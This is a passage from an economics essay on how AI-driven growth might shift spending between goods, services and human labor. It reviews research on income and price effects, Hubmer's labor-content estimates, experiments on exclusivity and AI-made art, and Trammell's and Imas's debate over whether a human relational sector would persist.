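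Besides the decomposition, the positive correlation between relative spending and relative quantities is evidence that income effects are substantial. Price effects alone can't produce it when σ_C is below 1. In the country data, the correlation is 0.96 for agriculture relative to manufacturing and 0.87 for services relative to manufacturing. The model of Comin and colleagues produces 0.94 and 0.71, although they did not use these correlations to estimate it.

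People mostly get richer because productivity rises, so faster productivity growth causes income effects as well as price effects, and AI would do the same. Dartmouth's article is therefore misleading when it contrasts preferences with productivity as if they were rival causes. The decomposition measures how much of the change came through income and how much through prices, and a large income effect is no evidence that technology was unimportant.

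### Why other studies find larger price effects

Boppart (2014) attributed the postwar US shift from goods to services about equally to prices and incomes. Comin and colleagues divide the economy into more sectors than Boppart's two, but that explains little of the disagreement. When they look only at the United States and merge agriculture with manufacturing, prices still account for just 26 percent of the shift.

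The choice of demand system matters more. With Boppart's PIGL preferences, the price elasticity of demand for services declines as the economy grows. Spending on services has grown faster than their relative price, and a declining elasticity allows prices to account for more of that growth. Comin and colleagues test this with an artificial panel of countries whose consumers have nonhomothetic CES preferences. When they fit PIGL preferences to these data, prices appear to explain four times as much of the variation as they do under nonhomothetic CES.

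This experiment shows that the choice of demand system alone can produce a disagreement of this size. It can't show which system describes real consumers, because the artificial consumers were given nonhomothetic CES preferences. On real data from the 39 countries, PIGL explains 13 percent of the variation within countries and Stone-Geary 14 percent, compared with 29 percent for nonhomothetic CES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PIGL, which has to treat agriculture and manufacturing as a single bundle when responding to income. Stone-Geary does badly for a different reason. Its best fit for the United States has almost no income effect, because the minimum amounts that create the effect never exceed 0.1 percent of spending.

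Estimates also differ depending on what counts as a service. In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) found that income effects dominated in the postwar United States when they classified spending by final product, but that price effects mattered more when they classified it by the industry that added the value.

A $20 shirt counts as $20 of manufacturing when demand is measured by final spending. If $12 of the price pays for design, transport and retailing, it counts as $8 of manufacturing and $12 of services when demand is measured by value added. A shopper can buy fewer shirts and more haircuts, but a shirt maker can't replace cloth with transport. Value added from different sectors is therefore likely to be less substitutable than finished products, which means a lower σ_C and larger price effects.

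Income effects are also smaller when measured in value added, because luxuries and necessities share many of the same inputs. Suppose that service industries contribute 50 cents of each dollar spent on goods and 80 cents of each dollar spent on services. When the household from the opening example moves from a 60–40 split between goods and services to an even one, the services share of its final spending rises by 10 percentage points, but the share that becomes value added in service industries rises by only 3 points, from 62 to 65 percent.

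Comin and colleagues nevertheless get similar results with value added. Their estimates of σ_C from American household data are then between 0.3 and 0.5, and the ranking of the income parameters doesn't change. Herrendorf and colleagues used Stone-Geary preferences, so the demand system may also explain some of this difference.

A forecast should use income and price effects estimated for the same kind of sectors as its model. Value-added estimates suit a model whose sectors are industries. A model whose sectors are finished products needs final-spending estimates, together with productivity growth along each product's whole supply chain, because AI might make trucking or accounting cheaper and those industries contribute to almost every product.

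The quality of price data probably also matters. When Comin and colleagues restrict the sample to the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the contribution of prices rises from 2 to 13 percent for agriculture and from 27 to 36 percent for services. They suggest that statistical agencies in these countries may measure prices better. Errors in measured prices usually make the response to prices look weaker than it is, so the worldwide figures may understate price effects.

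Recent American work supports a more even split between income and price effects. *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 1947 to 2018 to model five sectors that supply one another with materials and investment goods. It finds that income and relative prices contributed almost equally to the shift in consumption from nondurable goods to services. Changes in taste were generally minor and had essentially no effect before the 1980s. Comunale and Felice (2022) also conclude, from a panel of countries between 1960 and 2011, that both income and relative productivity helped reduce the employment share of farming, mining and manufacturing.

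Income effects appear to explain between half and three quarters of the shift toward services in the United States, and possibly more in the wider group of countries. A forecast without them omits a factor that has historically been at least as important as price effects. The evidence does not support treating price effects as minor either.

### What "services" contains

Services make up about four fifths of the American economy, so most of the remaining change in spending will happen within services, which include both software and childcare. A model with three sectors is therefore of little use for predicting how spending will change.

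Comin and colleagues also estimate versions with more sectors. When they separate housing, the largest broad category in the American survey, from other services, its ε is about 1.9. This is somewhat higher than the ε for other services, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Rent goes mostly to the owners of land and buildings, so a strong income effect for housing does little to raise labor's share of income.

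Among the nine sectors in the country data, agriculture and mining have the lowest income elasticities, and the combined sector of finance, insurance and real estate has the highest. The ranking is very similar in rich and poor countries. Much of the work in finance and insurance consists of processing documents and assessing risks, which AI systems can increasingly do. A strong income effect therefore doesn't guarantee that spending will move toward work that is hard to automate.

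The five-sector model of Foerster and colleagues instead separates "intellectual property products", including software, research and technical services, from services such as transport, health care, education and leisure.

| Share of US GDP | 1947 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Nondurable goods | 24.0% | 9.2% |
| Construction | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Intellectual property products | 4.3% | 12.7% |
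| Other services | 53.3% | 68.2% |

More than a third of the total rise in services came from intellectual property products. Businesses buy most of these products as inputs, and the products replaced durable goods in that role almost one for one. Foerster and colleagues attribute this shift mainly to technical change that made software and research more effective as inputs, and little of it to household demand.

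The country estimates rely on employment, which depends on what firms buy as well as what households buy. If a manufacturer replaces a machine operator with an outside software consultant, employment moves from manufacturing to services even though households buy the same things. Firms do more of this as countries get richer, so the estimates may count some of it as an income effect. The American household survey avoids the problem because it records only what families buy.

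AI would also affect the same two groups of services differently. Software and technical work are already among the main uses of AI, so the relative price of these services could fall quickly. In health care and education, AI could take over diagnosis or lesson planning without replacing nurses or classroom teachers. If one group becomes much cheaper than the other, an average price for all services will not describe either.

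### From past estimates to an AI forecast

Comin and colleagues calculate that US real consumption rose 3.2-fold between 1950 and 2000. At 30 percent growth a year, the same increase would take less than five years. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore soon involve incomes higher than any in these datasets.

The next table applies the two main sets of estimates to a household that starts with the average budget in the American survey: 12 percent on food at home, 27 percent on manufactures and 61 percent on services. The calculation is illustrative and does not appear in the research that produced the estimates.

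| Change | Services share, US household estimates | Services share, 39-country estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 61% |
| Budget grows 22 percent, prices constant | 63% | 62% |
| Budget grows tenfold, prices constant | 81% | 69% |
| Budget grows a hundredfold, prices constant | 90% | 74% |
| Food and manufactures become 100 times cheaper relative to services, standard of living constant | 98% | 92% |

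The two sets of estimates, like the Stone-Geary and PIGL formulas, nearly agree after a decade of ordinary growth (the second row) but diverge once the budget is a hundred times larger, here by 16 percentage points. The estimates are closer in the last row because σ_C is well below 1 in both, so a hundredfold change in relative prices moves nearly all spending to services.

The historical split between income and price effects is also a poor guide to what would happen under explosive growth. In the country estimates, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of services shifts the ratio of services to manufacturing about six times as much as a 1 percent rise in real consumption does (1 compared with 0.17). Income effects still dominate the decomposition because, within countries, real consumption moved about ten times as much as the relative price of services, judging by the variances that Comin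 and colleagues report.

AI could change that balance. Suppose it makes manufactures 100 times cheaper relative to services and raises real consumption tenfold. With the country estimates, the price effect would multiply the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactures by about 7, and the income effect by only 1.2. With the American household estimates, the figures would be about 30 and 3. Price effects would then dominate the decomposition, even though consumers' preferences had not changed.

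Foerster and colleagues project long-run trends in productivity and other fundamentals, and expect structural change in the US economy to continue over the next two decades, but more slowly than before. Their forecast is a reasonable baseline if the economy keeps growing at about its usual rate, but explosive growth from AI would break the trends it is based on.

New products are a further problem for these estimates. Surveys show what rich families buy from the goods available today, which is a useful guide to what others will buy if they soon become equally rich. But a family a hundred times richer in an economy transformed by AI would choose from different goods. The estimates use a fixed income parameter for each existing sector, even though the products in a sector can change completely.

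The estimates also don't measure the elasticity of substitution between human-made and machine-made goods, which mattered most in the two-good economy. They support a σ_C below 1 between broad categories, where large differences in need limit substitution. A human tutor and an AI tutor both belong to education, and they could be close substitutes even though education and clothing are not. Anyone who applies a σ_C of 0.5 from these studies to human-made and machine-made goods is assuming that families substitute between the two tutors about as readily as between clothes and medical care.

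## Do richer people buy more human labor? Spending data, experiments and new products

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, traced US household spending to the workers who earn part of it and found that richer households spend a larger fraction of their money on labor-intensive goods and services. Yet labor's share of American income fell in the same decades that the country got richer.

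### How much labor a household buys

A 2018 draft of Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* uses the Consumer Expenditure Survey from 1980 to 2015. The sample has 91,894 households with a head aged 25 to 65, and the survey sorts their purchases into as many as 524 categories.

To find out how much of each purchase goes to workers, Hubmer turns to official input-output tables, which record what about 400 industries buy from one another. The labor content of a good is

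θ = v × w + (1 − v) × (average labor content of the inputs)

where v is the fraction of the price that the final producer keeps as wages and profits, and w is the workers' fraction of that amount. Suppose a restaurant keeps 60 cents of each dollar and pays 45 of them to its staff. It spends the other 40 cents on food, and half of the price of food goes to workers somewhere along the supply chain. The meal's labor content is then 65 percent. The figure for food depends in turn on tractors and trucking, so Hubmer solves the equations for all goods at once. The result is a panel of 373 goods and services, 362 of which enter the main regressions.

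Counting labor along the whole supply chain avoids a common distortion caused by outsourcing. If a carmaker hires an outside company to clean its factory, labor's share of the car industry's income may fall, even though just as much labor goes into each car.

The labor content of spending, meaning the share that goes to workers, is 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. If a household spends $100,000, workers receive $6,000 to $8,000 more when it buys the richer household's mix of goods and services than when it buys the poorer one's. The pattern holds in every decade of the data. Correcting for imports or for differences in profit margins hardly changes the gap, according to Hubmer's *Supplement* to the published article (2023).

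| Category | Labor content | Budget share of the richest quarter relative to the poorest | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 17% | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Utilities | 43% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactures | 56% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Cars, electronics and similar manufactures | 66% | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 66% | 2.68 | 1.97 |
| Restaurants and hotels | 71% | 1.65 | 1.68 |
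| Retail trade | 72% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Health care | 75% | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Education | 79% | 2.43 | 1.43 |

Labor content doesn't measure whether customers care that a person did the work. Cars and electronics contain as much labor as arts and entertainment, but a car buyer probably wouldn't object if robots did the work, while a concertgoer might.

Much of the pattern also comes from housing. The aggregate labor share depends on the spending-weighted covariance between labor content and income elasticity across goods. The sector averages in the supplement imply a covariance of about 0.055. More than half of this arises because poor households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on housing, which employs few people. If housing spending rose in proportion to income, the covariance would be only about 0.02.

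Hubmer shows that the relationship between labor content and the spending of the rich stays positive and statistically significant when any one broad sector is left out. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain. Comin and colleagues estimated that demand for housing rises faster with income than demand for other services, which would make housing a luxury. If housing had an income elasticity of 1.2, the covariance between labor content and the spending of the rich would almost disappear.

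Differences in taste are a smaller concern. Educated people smoke less and read more, and they may buy different things for reasons other than money. Controlling for education and occupation lowers the covariance by about 20 percent. Hubmer doubts this correction is appropriate, because education levels rise as economies grow.

A forecaster who divides consumption only into manufactures and services would miss the effect, because the two have similar labor content and the covariance is close to zero. Dividing consumption into nine sectors captures almost two thirds of the effect, and using 22 sectors captures more than 90 percent. The three-sector models that economists use to study structural change are therefore too coarse to show how rising incomes affect labor's share.

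### Why labor's share fell anyway

In Hubmer's model, two forces change labor's share of income, θ:

change in θ = (g/η) × Cov + ((η − 1)/η) × θ(1 − θ) × (g_L − g_K)

The first term is the income effect, where g is growth in real income and Cov is the covariance just described. In the second term, g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labor and capital, adjusted for productivity, and η is an average of the elasticity between capital and labor in production and the elasticity between goods in consumption (σ_C). η would equal the production elasticity if all goods had the same labor content, and σ_C if people alone made some goods and machines alone made the rest, as in the two-good economy.

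Hubmer estimates the production elasticity from the falling price of equipment and software, which became 6.3 percent cheaper each year relative to consumer goods between 1982 and 2007. Labor content fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points per decade, and by 1.4 points outside manufacturing. It fell most in goods whose production relies heavily on equipment, which suggests that cheaper machines replaced workers. Hubmer's preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.35.

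To separate the forces, Hubmer runs the model with and without income effects, then repeats both runs with σ_C set to 1. The results are in percentage points of national income.

| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change in labor's share | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |
| Change in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
| Capital replacing labor in production | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Income effect | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
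| Consumers responding to relative prices | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Before 1982, the income effect was strong enough to offset the replacement of workers by machines. Equipment prices then began to fall faster, and this replacement outweighed the income effect.

The decomposition depends on a production elasticity above 1, which Hubmer acknowledges is higher than most estimates. Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti use, describes substitution within industries. Hubmer's estimate also includes firms that outsource work or switch inputs, so it should be higher, but it's unclear whether that explains the whole gap. If the true elasticity were below 1, cheaper machines would have raised labor's share, and something else would have to explain its decline. Rising profit margins are one candidate, but Hubmer finds they explain little of the difference between goods.

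Direct accounting measures the demand side without depending on the elasticity. Between 1982 and 2012, shifts in consumer spending between goods raised the labor content of consumption by 3.0 percentage points, while falling labor content within goods lowered it by 8.5 points. Investment spending did not shift toward labor-intensive goods, and its labor content fell by 13 points. Firms buy machines and buildings to produce things, so one wouldn't expect them to shift toward labor-intensive goods as they grow. The income effect would therefore be weaker in an economy that invests much more of its output, as many explosive growth models predict.

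Including income effects also raises Hubmer's estimate of σ_C from 0.76 to 1.51. The lower figure matches the one Acemoglu and Guerrieri found with homothetic preferences. In the two-good economy, a σ_C of 1.51 would drive labor's share toward zero in the long run. However, Hubmer calculated the 1.51 from prices predicted by the model instead of recorded prices, and it describes substitution among hundreds of existing products, few of which depend on a human maker.

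The effect of explosive growth on labor's share depends heavily on the source of the growth. As an illustration, consider Hubmer's formula for an economy growing 30 percent a year, with θ at 58 percent, a covariance of 0.055 and η at 1.37. If all the growth comes from technology that improves every kind of production equally, only the income effect operates, and labor's share rises by about 1 percentage point a year. If instead effective labor grows 2 percent a year and more or better machines supply the rest of the growth, effective capital has to grow almost 70 percent a year, and labor's share falls by about 3 points a year despite the same income effect. AI-driven growth would probably look more like the second case. With η at 0.5, the formula's second term would change sign and labor's share would rise quickly.

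### Experiments on exclusivity and AI-made art

Spending data can't show why rich people buy labor-intensive things. Imas suggests they do so partly because they want what other people want but can't have. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) models this desire by adding a term to the buyer's utility that grows with how much more someone else would have enjoyed the object.

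They tested the idea in four experiments:

- In the first, participants stated the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the study. When the experimenter announced that a random subset of people would not be allowed to buy it, the others offered nearly 50 percent more.
- The second used auctions. Four bidders who knew that two other people had been shut out bid nearly 60 percent more on average than six bidders did when everyone could take part. The effect disappeared when the bidders knew that those shut out wanted the shirt less than they did.
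- In the third, an anonymous online study, people offered more for an art print as the number of others who might be barred from buying it rose. This did not happen if they had learned that the others wanted the print less.
- The fourth asked 100 people to value the same print in two scenarios. Median willingness to pay was 50 percent higher if only 60 randomly chosen participants would get the chance to buy.

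Imas says in *What will be scarce?* that willingness to pay roughly doubled. The published increases are closer to 50 percent, which is still large for an identical product.

Random exclusion is a good test because it gives people no information about the quality of the shirt or the print. But the experiments used ordinary manufactured objects, so they show that people value exclusivity without testing whether they value human work. A company could satisfy the desire for exclusivity with a limited edition from an automated factory.

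In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints that came with different descriptions of how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-made art. Imas attributes the difference to AI art seeming reproducible even if the seller promises to make just one copy. If the two kinds of print were worth the same in large editions, a unique human-made print would sell for about 19 percent more than a unique AI-made one. That is a modest advantage for the artist, and machine production might easily be more than 19 percent cheaper.

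Neither set of experiments measured how willingness to pay changes with income. For human-made goods to take a growing share of spending, people must be willing to pay proportionally more for the human element as they get richer. A constant 19 percent premium would not by itself raise that share.

*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also found that participants valued art more when they believed a person had made it than when they believed an AI had, with joint work in between. Without labels, though, people struggle to tell human and AI pictures apart and tend to prefer the AI ones. Buyers who prefer human work therefore need proof of who made it, which is easy to provide for a live performance and harder for an illustration or a song online.

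Buyers in real markets accept machine-made substitutes at least some of the time. An article from Stanford's business school describes research by Goldberg and Lam on a market for creative goods. They conclude that AI output substitutes for human work there, and they see no case for banning it, given the benefits to consumers. Unlike bidders in an art experiment, who are thinking about the artist, these buyers may just need a picture for a website.

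Imas's main commercial example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, then reversed course and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credits handwritten notes on cups and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay. Coffee machines have existed for a long time, so the baristas must offer something else worth paying for. But Trammell expects that nearly everyone will eventually prefer driverless taxis. Taxi passengers mostly want to get somewhere, and a stranger in the front seat can be a drawback.

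### Imas's case for a large human sector

Imas combines this evidence with the theory of structural change. If AI makes ordinary products cheap, Imas expects income and price effects to move spending toward the "relational sector", where the person providing the service is part of its value.

The relational sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, religious work and many local services, as well as art and live performance. Together with similar categories, these employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

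Imas argues that spending and jobs will move toward the relational sector, and that this sector will be large enough to keep labor a substantial part of the economy. Labor's share of income could still fall, and Imas writes that it "may well shrink as automation progresses." Imas limits the argument mainly to rich countries. Poor countries that make standardized products for export might lose those industries without having the income to support a large relational sector.

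This claim is compatible with Hubmer's results, in which demand moved toward labor-intensive goods while labor's share fell. It is also hard to test, because Imas does not quantify "substantial." If labor's share fell from 58 percent to 20 percent, millions of people could still have relational jobs, but capital owners would receive most of the country's income. Trammell points out that a share below 5 percent, or one earned mostly by a few star entertainers, would affect inequality in much the same way as a share of zero.

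Employment in today's relational occupations probably overstates how much people value the human element. A nurse reassures patients but also gives injections and fills in records, and a patient might be happy for a machine to do the last two. Imas expects machines to take over such tasks and the human part to become the main thing customers pay for. That could raise the value of a nurse's time or mean that a hospital needs far fewer nurses. Some spending on relational services also goes to the owners of clinics and hotels.

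Imas also argues that the nature of relational demand keeps labor's share from falling to zero. As the two-good models showed, this requires demand for human services to remain strong even as they become extremely expensive relative to everything else, which today's income elasticities can't establish.

### New products that machines can make

Trammell objects that AI will make existing products cheaper and also help invent new ones, most of which machines will make.

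Soft drinks illustrate the argument. If the only sodas were Coke and 7Up, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, people would eventually spend most of their soda money on Coke. The amount of soda per American has grown many times over in the past century, and the Coca-Cola Company can restrict the supply of Coke to the most profitable level. Yet Trammell reports that the original Coke's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today. Competitors developed hundreds of other drinks rather than just making more 7Up, and many customers liked those drinks as much as Coke.

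The same reasoning applies over much longer periods. Almost none of the world's income today is spent on songs performed in person. In the United States, the whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1 percent of GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6 percent. Yet an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singing would one day dominate the economy, because Mongolians would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts until they had all they wanted, while a song would always take as much labor as before. Trammell argues that this didn't happen because people invented things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

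In mathematical terms, new products raise a ceiling. Trammell writes utility as

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods, L is the amount of human services, and N is the most utility that machine-made goods could provide in any quantity. With a fixed N, people eventually have enough of these goods, and labor's share of spending approaches 100 percent, as in Trammell's simpler two-good example. The next table shows what happens to labor's share if N rises as machine output grows. It starts with N at 10 and keeps L at 1.

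| Machine-made goods, K | N stays at 10 | N rises with the square root of K | N rises in proportion to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, new products delay the rise in labor's share but don't prevent it. If inventions come from outside the economy, N has to grow almost as fast as K to keep labor's share down.

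The condition is much weaker if machines can invent. Their owners can then use them for research when people have enough of the existing products, so machines remain valuable. In Trammell's formula, labor's share tends to zero even if each doubling of research raises the ceiling by just a few percent, although this might take a very long time. Because new ideas are hard to find, research absorbs a growing fraction of income. Trammell notes that research has taken a rising share of income, while live music has not.

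This version of the model assumes that inventions improve only machine-made goods. Trammell concedes that better sound equipment has made concerts more enjoyable, but expects advanced technology to improve the machine-made alternatives at least as much. Imas thinks many of the new products will themselves be relational, though both predictions are guesses about things no one has invented yet.

Rising spending on human services can also encourage companies to develop substitutes for them. Companies tend to invent for growing markets, and markets for luxuries grow fastest as people get richer. Suppose human services account for 10 percent of spending in an economy of 100, and later for 50 percent in an economy of 1,000. A machine-made substitute that won a tenth of the market would earn 1 a year at first and 50 a year later. Trammell therefore expects the high price of human work to attract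 competition, just as the high price of a popular soda would.

But inventors can also create new luxuries that require human labor, as in Struck and Velic's quality ladder. AI could speed up the invention of such luxuries, though it would reduce labor's share if it could make them as soon as they were invented.

Research could also weaken the cost disease if it follows spending. In the earlier economy with food, repairs and entertainment, rising incomes moved most spending to entertainment, where productivity grew 1.5 percent a year. If the growing market attracted enough research to raise that rate to 3 percent, repairs would keep about 62 percent of spending in the long run and entertainment 38 percent. GDP growth would settle at about 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.5. The gain is small because productivity in repairs would still grow only 1 percent a year. Research may not raise productivity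 much in services whose value comes from a person's time and attention.

### What today's rich can and can't show

Imas points to billionaires, who already have access to every machine-made product and still buy handmade clothes, original art and meals prepared by personal chefs. Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that this evidence is misleading. Rich people have spent more than poor people on personal service since the Dark Ages, but nobody could have predicted how an American earning $40,000 would live in 2026 by looking at someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. Medieval lords kept musicians and servants partly because they had no recordings or washing machines. Today's billionaires may employ chefs and trainers only because no one has yet invented something they would prefer.

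Hubmer's data support Trammell on this point. Households with the same real income bought less labor in the 2000s than in the 1980s, mainly because technology had reduced the labor content of most goods. Labor's share of spending is higher for rich households than for poor ones, by about as much as the national labor share has fallen since the early 1980s. A family that moved from the 10th to the 90th percentile over those years could therefore have ended up with about the same share of labor in its basket.

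Imas answers that medieval lords are a poor comparison because they had no automated alternative to human service, while rich people today do and still choose human service for many things. This reply is fair where machines make good substitutes, as with clothes and recorded music. It is weaker for childcare, nursing and cooking, where robots can't yet do the whole job and a rich family has little choice but to hire someone.

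Weavers and furniture makers lost most of their customers to factories, although people had valued their skill. Imas attributes this to tight budgets, since a factory-made shirt met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the cost. People who can easily afford enough shirts may go back to caring who made them, but American incomes have risen enormously since the early factories and most people still buy factory-made shirts.

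Imas also objects that Trammell uses performers as a proxy for all human services. Performers' tiny share of spending is weak evidence about health care and education, which are much larger and have grown as countries became richer. Imas has accepted that their questions overlap. They disagree mainly about how much of these larger services people would still want from a human if a machine could match the human in every other respect. A family may hire a teacher because they want a person who knows their child or because they want the child to learn algebra. Spending data can't separate these reasons, because so far both have led to hiring a teacher.

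### Time, scarce goods and contests

Even people who enjoy human services have limited time for them, and better machine-made entertainment makes that time more valuable. A film costs little to watch, but many people would pay to avoid spending two hours on one they only mildly like. Trammell notes that space at home is also limited, so a handmade chair takes up room that a more comfortable one could fill.

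There are enough hours in the week for a large relational sector. If half of all adults worked 40 hours a week in one-to-one services, the average adult would need to spend 20 hours a week as a customer. Demand would depend on whether people enjoyed those hours more than the alternatives. Therapy and concerts take up the customer's time, but childcare and cleaning save it. Better leisure activities would increase demand for these time-saving services, though parents might be equally willing to save time with a machine once they trusted it.

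Money that people don't spend on machine-made goods might also go to scarce things other than labor, such as natural resources, exclusive flight paths and patented products. If scarcity alone determined what came to dominate spending, minerals would be as likely to dominate it as the work of musicians. Mining accounts for 1.2 percent of US GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation.

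Contests can keep machines valuable in another way. Suppose an advertisement's value to a company depends on how much it raises the company's share of all advertising. If every company doubles its advertising, one more advertisement raises that share by half as much as before. Companies will then pay half as much for each advertisement but buy twice as many, so total spending stays the same. Trammell applies this reasoning to cybersecurity, lawsuits and military equipment, with different results for each. If lawyers on both sides have already made every useful argument, further legal work is almost worthless and legal work's share of spending falls. If the larger army nearly always wins, an extra weapon can remain as valuable as before, and military spending can take a growing share of income.

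A contest that takes a constant share of spending keeps labor's share below 100 percent but does not push it to zero, whereas spending with no natural limit could. Trammell gives the example of a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible and values each additional one as much as the last. If machines can build more machines, one such person who keeps accumulating machines could eventually own so much that labor's share becomes negligible, even if everyone else spends their money on concerts.

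Competition for status could push spending toward human labor or away from it. Imas expects it to sustain demand for human-made things. His experiments with Madarász are evidence that people want what others lack, but not that only human services can satisfy that desire. Rich people also gain status by owning sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies. Those who compete through productive investments will tend to get richer than those who spend on personal staff, so the investors' preferences will have more influence on demand over time.

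## What national accounts and industry data show about composition and growth

Since the Second World War, the shift of spending toward services has slowed US growth by roughly a fifth of a percentage point a year. That is tiny compared with a forecast of 30 percent growth, but the slowdown occurred in an economy where most sectors' productivity grew at fairly similar rates.

### How much the rise of services has slowed growth

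Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, use data on 63 industries to measure how much growth the economy lost to structural change. They calculate each industry's growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't account for. TFP growth for the whole economy is the average across industries, weighted by their shares of value added. They then repeat the calculation with every share fixed at its average for 1948 to 1952. The gap between the two results is the growth lost.

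| Period | Loss, in percentage points | TFP growth with early postwar shares | Actual TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 0.09 | 1.08% | 1.00% |
| 1959–1969 | 0.21 | 1.30% | 1.10% |
| 1969–1979 | 0.17 | 0.53% | 0.35% |
| 1979–1989 | 0.48 | 0.76% | 0.28% |
| 1989–1999 | 0.34 | 0.84% | 0.50% |
| 1999–2009 | 0.26 | 0.51% | 0.25% |
| 2009–2019 | 0.13 | 0.61% | 0.48% |
| Whole period | 0.24 | 0.81% | 0.57% |

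If the mix of industries had stayed as it was in the early postwar years, total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 18 percent higher by 2019. The changing mix slowed TFP growth most in the 1980s and has slowed it less since, so growth is not yet heading toward zero, as Baumol expected it would. The changing mix reduced labor productivity growth by an average of only 0.16 percentage points, partly because many slow-improving industries added capital quickly.

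León-Ledesma and Moro (2020), in *The Rise of Services and Balanced Growth in Theory and Data*, reach a similar figure with a two-sector model that uses Boppart's PIGL preferences. Between 1950 and 2015, services grew from 39 to 68.5 percent of US consumer spending, while their price rose 1.49 percent a year relative to goods. In the model, annual growth in GDP per person falls from 2.31 to 1.96 percent. Multiplying the 29-percentage-point shift toward services by the 1.49 percent price gap gives 0.43 points. Consumption is about 80 percent of GDP, so GDP growth falls by about 0.34 points, close to the model's result. The average loss over the whole period is about half that.

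Such a decline is hard to see in the raw figures because annual US growth has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. León-Ledesma and Moro's model economy grows at a steady 2.77 percent when they measure GDP in units of goods, and its growth slows only when they use chain-weighted GDP.

Future losses could be larger than the past one. By the same arithmetic, if services became 30 percent more expensive each year relative to goods, the same shift in spending would lower GDP growth by about 7 percentage points.

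The rise of services also makes machines cheaper relative to consumption. In the model, the goods sector produces all capital, while consumers spend a growing share on services, whose relative prices rise. Real investment therefore grows faster than GDP, even though investment's share of spending stays constant. In data from many countries, a services share that is 10 percent higher is associated with a real investment rate about 6 percent higher, and the model calibrated to the United States produces almost the same figure. In the model, however, an extra unit of capital added 34 percent less to GDP in 2015 than in 1950. This is a mild version of the earlier example in which robot factories kept expanding while GDP growth faded.

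### Whether the loss will grow

Goods industries now make up only about a fifth of the US economy, so little activity is left to shift from goods to services. Duernecker and colleagues therefore divide services into "progressive" ones, where labor productivity has grown 2.35 percent a year since 1947, and "stagnant" ones, where it has grown 0.33 percent a year.

Duernecker and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.27 between goods and services but 1.03 between progressive and stagnant services. Household survey data also give an elasticity above 1 within services. Stagnant services are luxuries, which tends to raise their share of spending as incomes grow. But Duernecker and colleagues prove that with an elasticity above 1, stagnant services can come to dominate the economy only if their productivity grows fast enough. If it barely grows, they become so expensive that people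 gradually abandon them, however strong the income effect.

They project a correspondingly mild slowdown through 2089. If each sector's productivity keeps growing at its 1999–2019 rate, annual overall productivity growth falls from 0.81 percent in the first two decades to 0.74 percent in the last two. Even if productivity in stagnant services stops growing, the overall rate falls only from 0.73 to 0.65 percent.

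For explosive growth, the elasticity of substitution within services matters much more. Suppose households split their services budget evenly between progressive and stagnant services. Progressive services then become a thousand times cheaper, while stagnant services never improve. Under Duernecker and colleagues' estimates, the price effect multiplies the ratio of stagnant to progressive spending by about 0.8, and the income effect multiplies it by 1.4. Stagnant services end up with about 53 percent of the budget, and total services output rises almost thirtyfold. If the elasticity were 0.5 and income had no effect on budget shares, stagnant services would end up with 97 percent of the budget, and output would rise less than fourfold.

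I wouldn't put much weight on the thirtyfold figure.

Duernecker and colleagues acknowledge that an elasticity of exactly 1 fits the national data almost as well as their estimate of 1.03. Their two groups of services, progressive and stagnant, don't correspond to machine-made and human-made services. Performing arts and social assistance count as progressive, while computer systems design and data processing count as stagnant. The elasticity between these groups is therefore weak evidence about whether people would give up a human therapist for a cheap machine.

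Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the loss from structural change to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where certain stagnant services have expanded substantially.

In slides from July 2026, Foerster and colleagues forecast the composition of the US economy. They first remove movements in the data that last less than about 20 years, then make two forecasts. One extends the remaining trends in each sector's share of GDP. The other extends trends in productivity, tastes, trade and production methods, and derives the shares from their five-sector model. The table shows changes over 20 years, in percentage points of GDP.

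| Sector | Historical average | Trend forecast, 2018–2038 | Model forecast, 2018–2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Nondurable goods | −4.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| Construction | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Intellectual property products | +2.3 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
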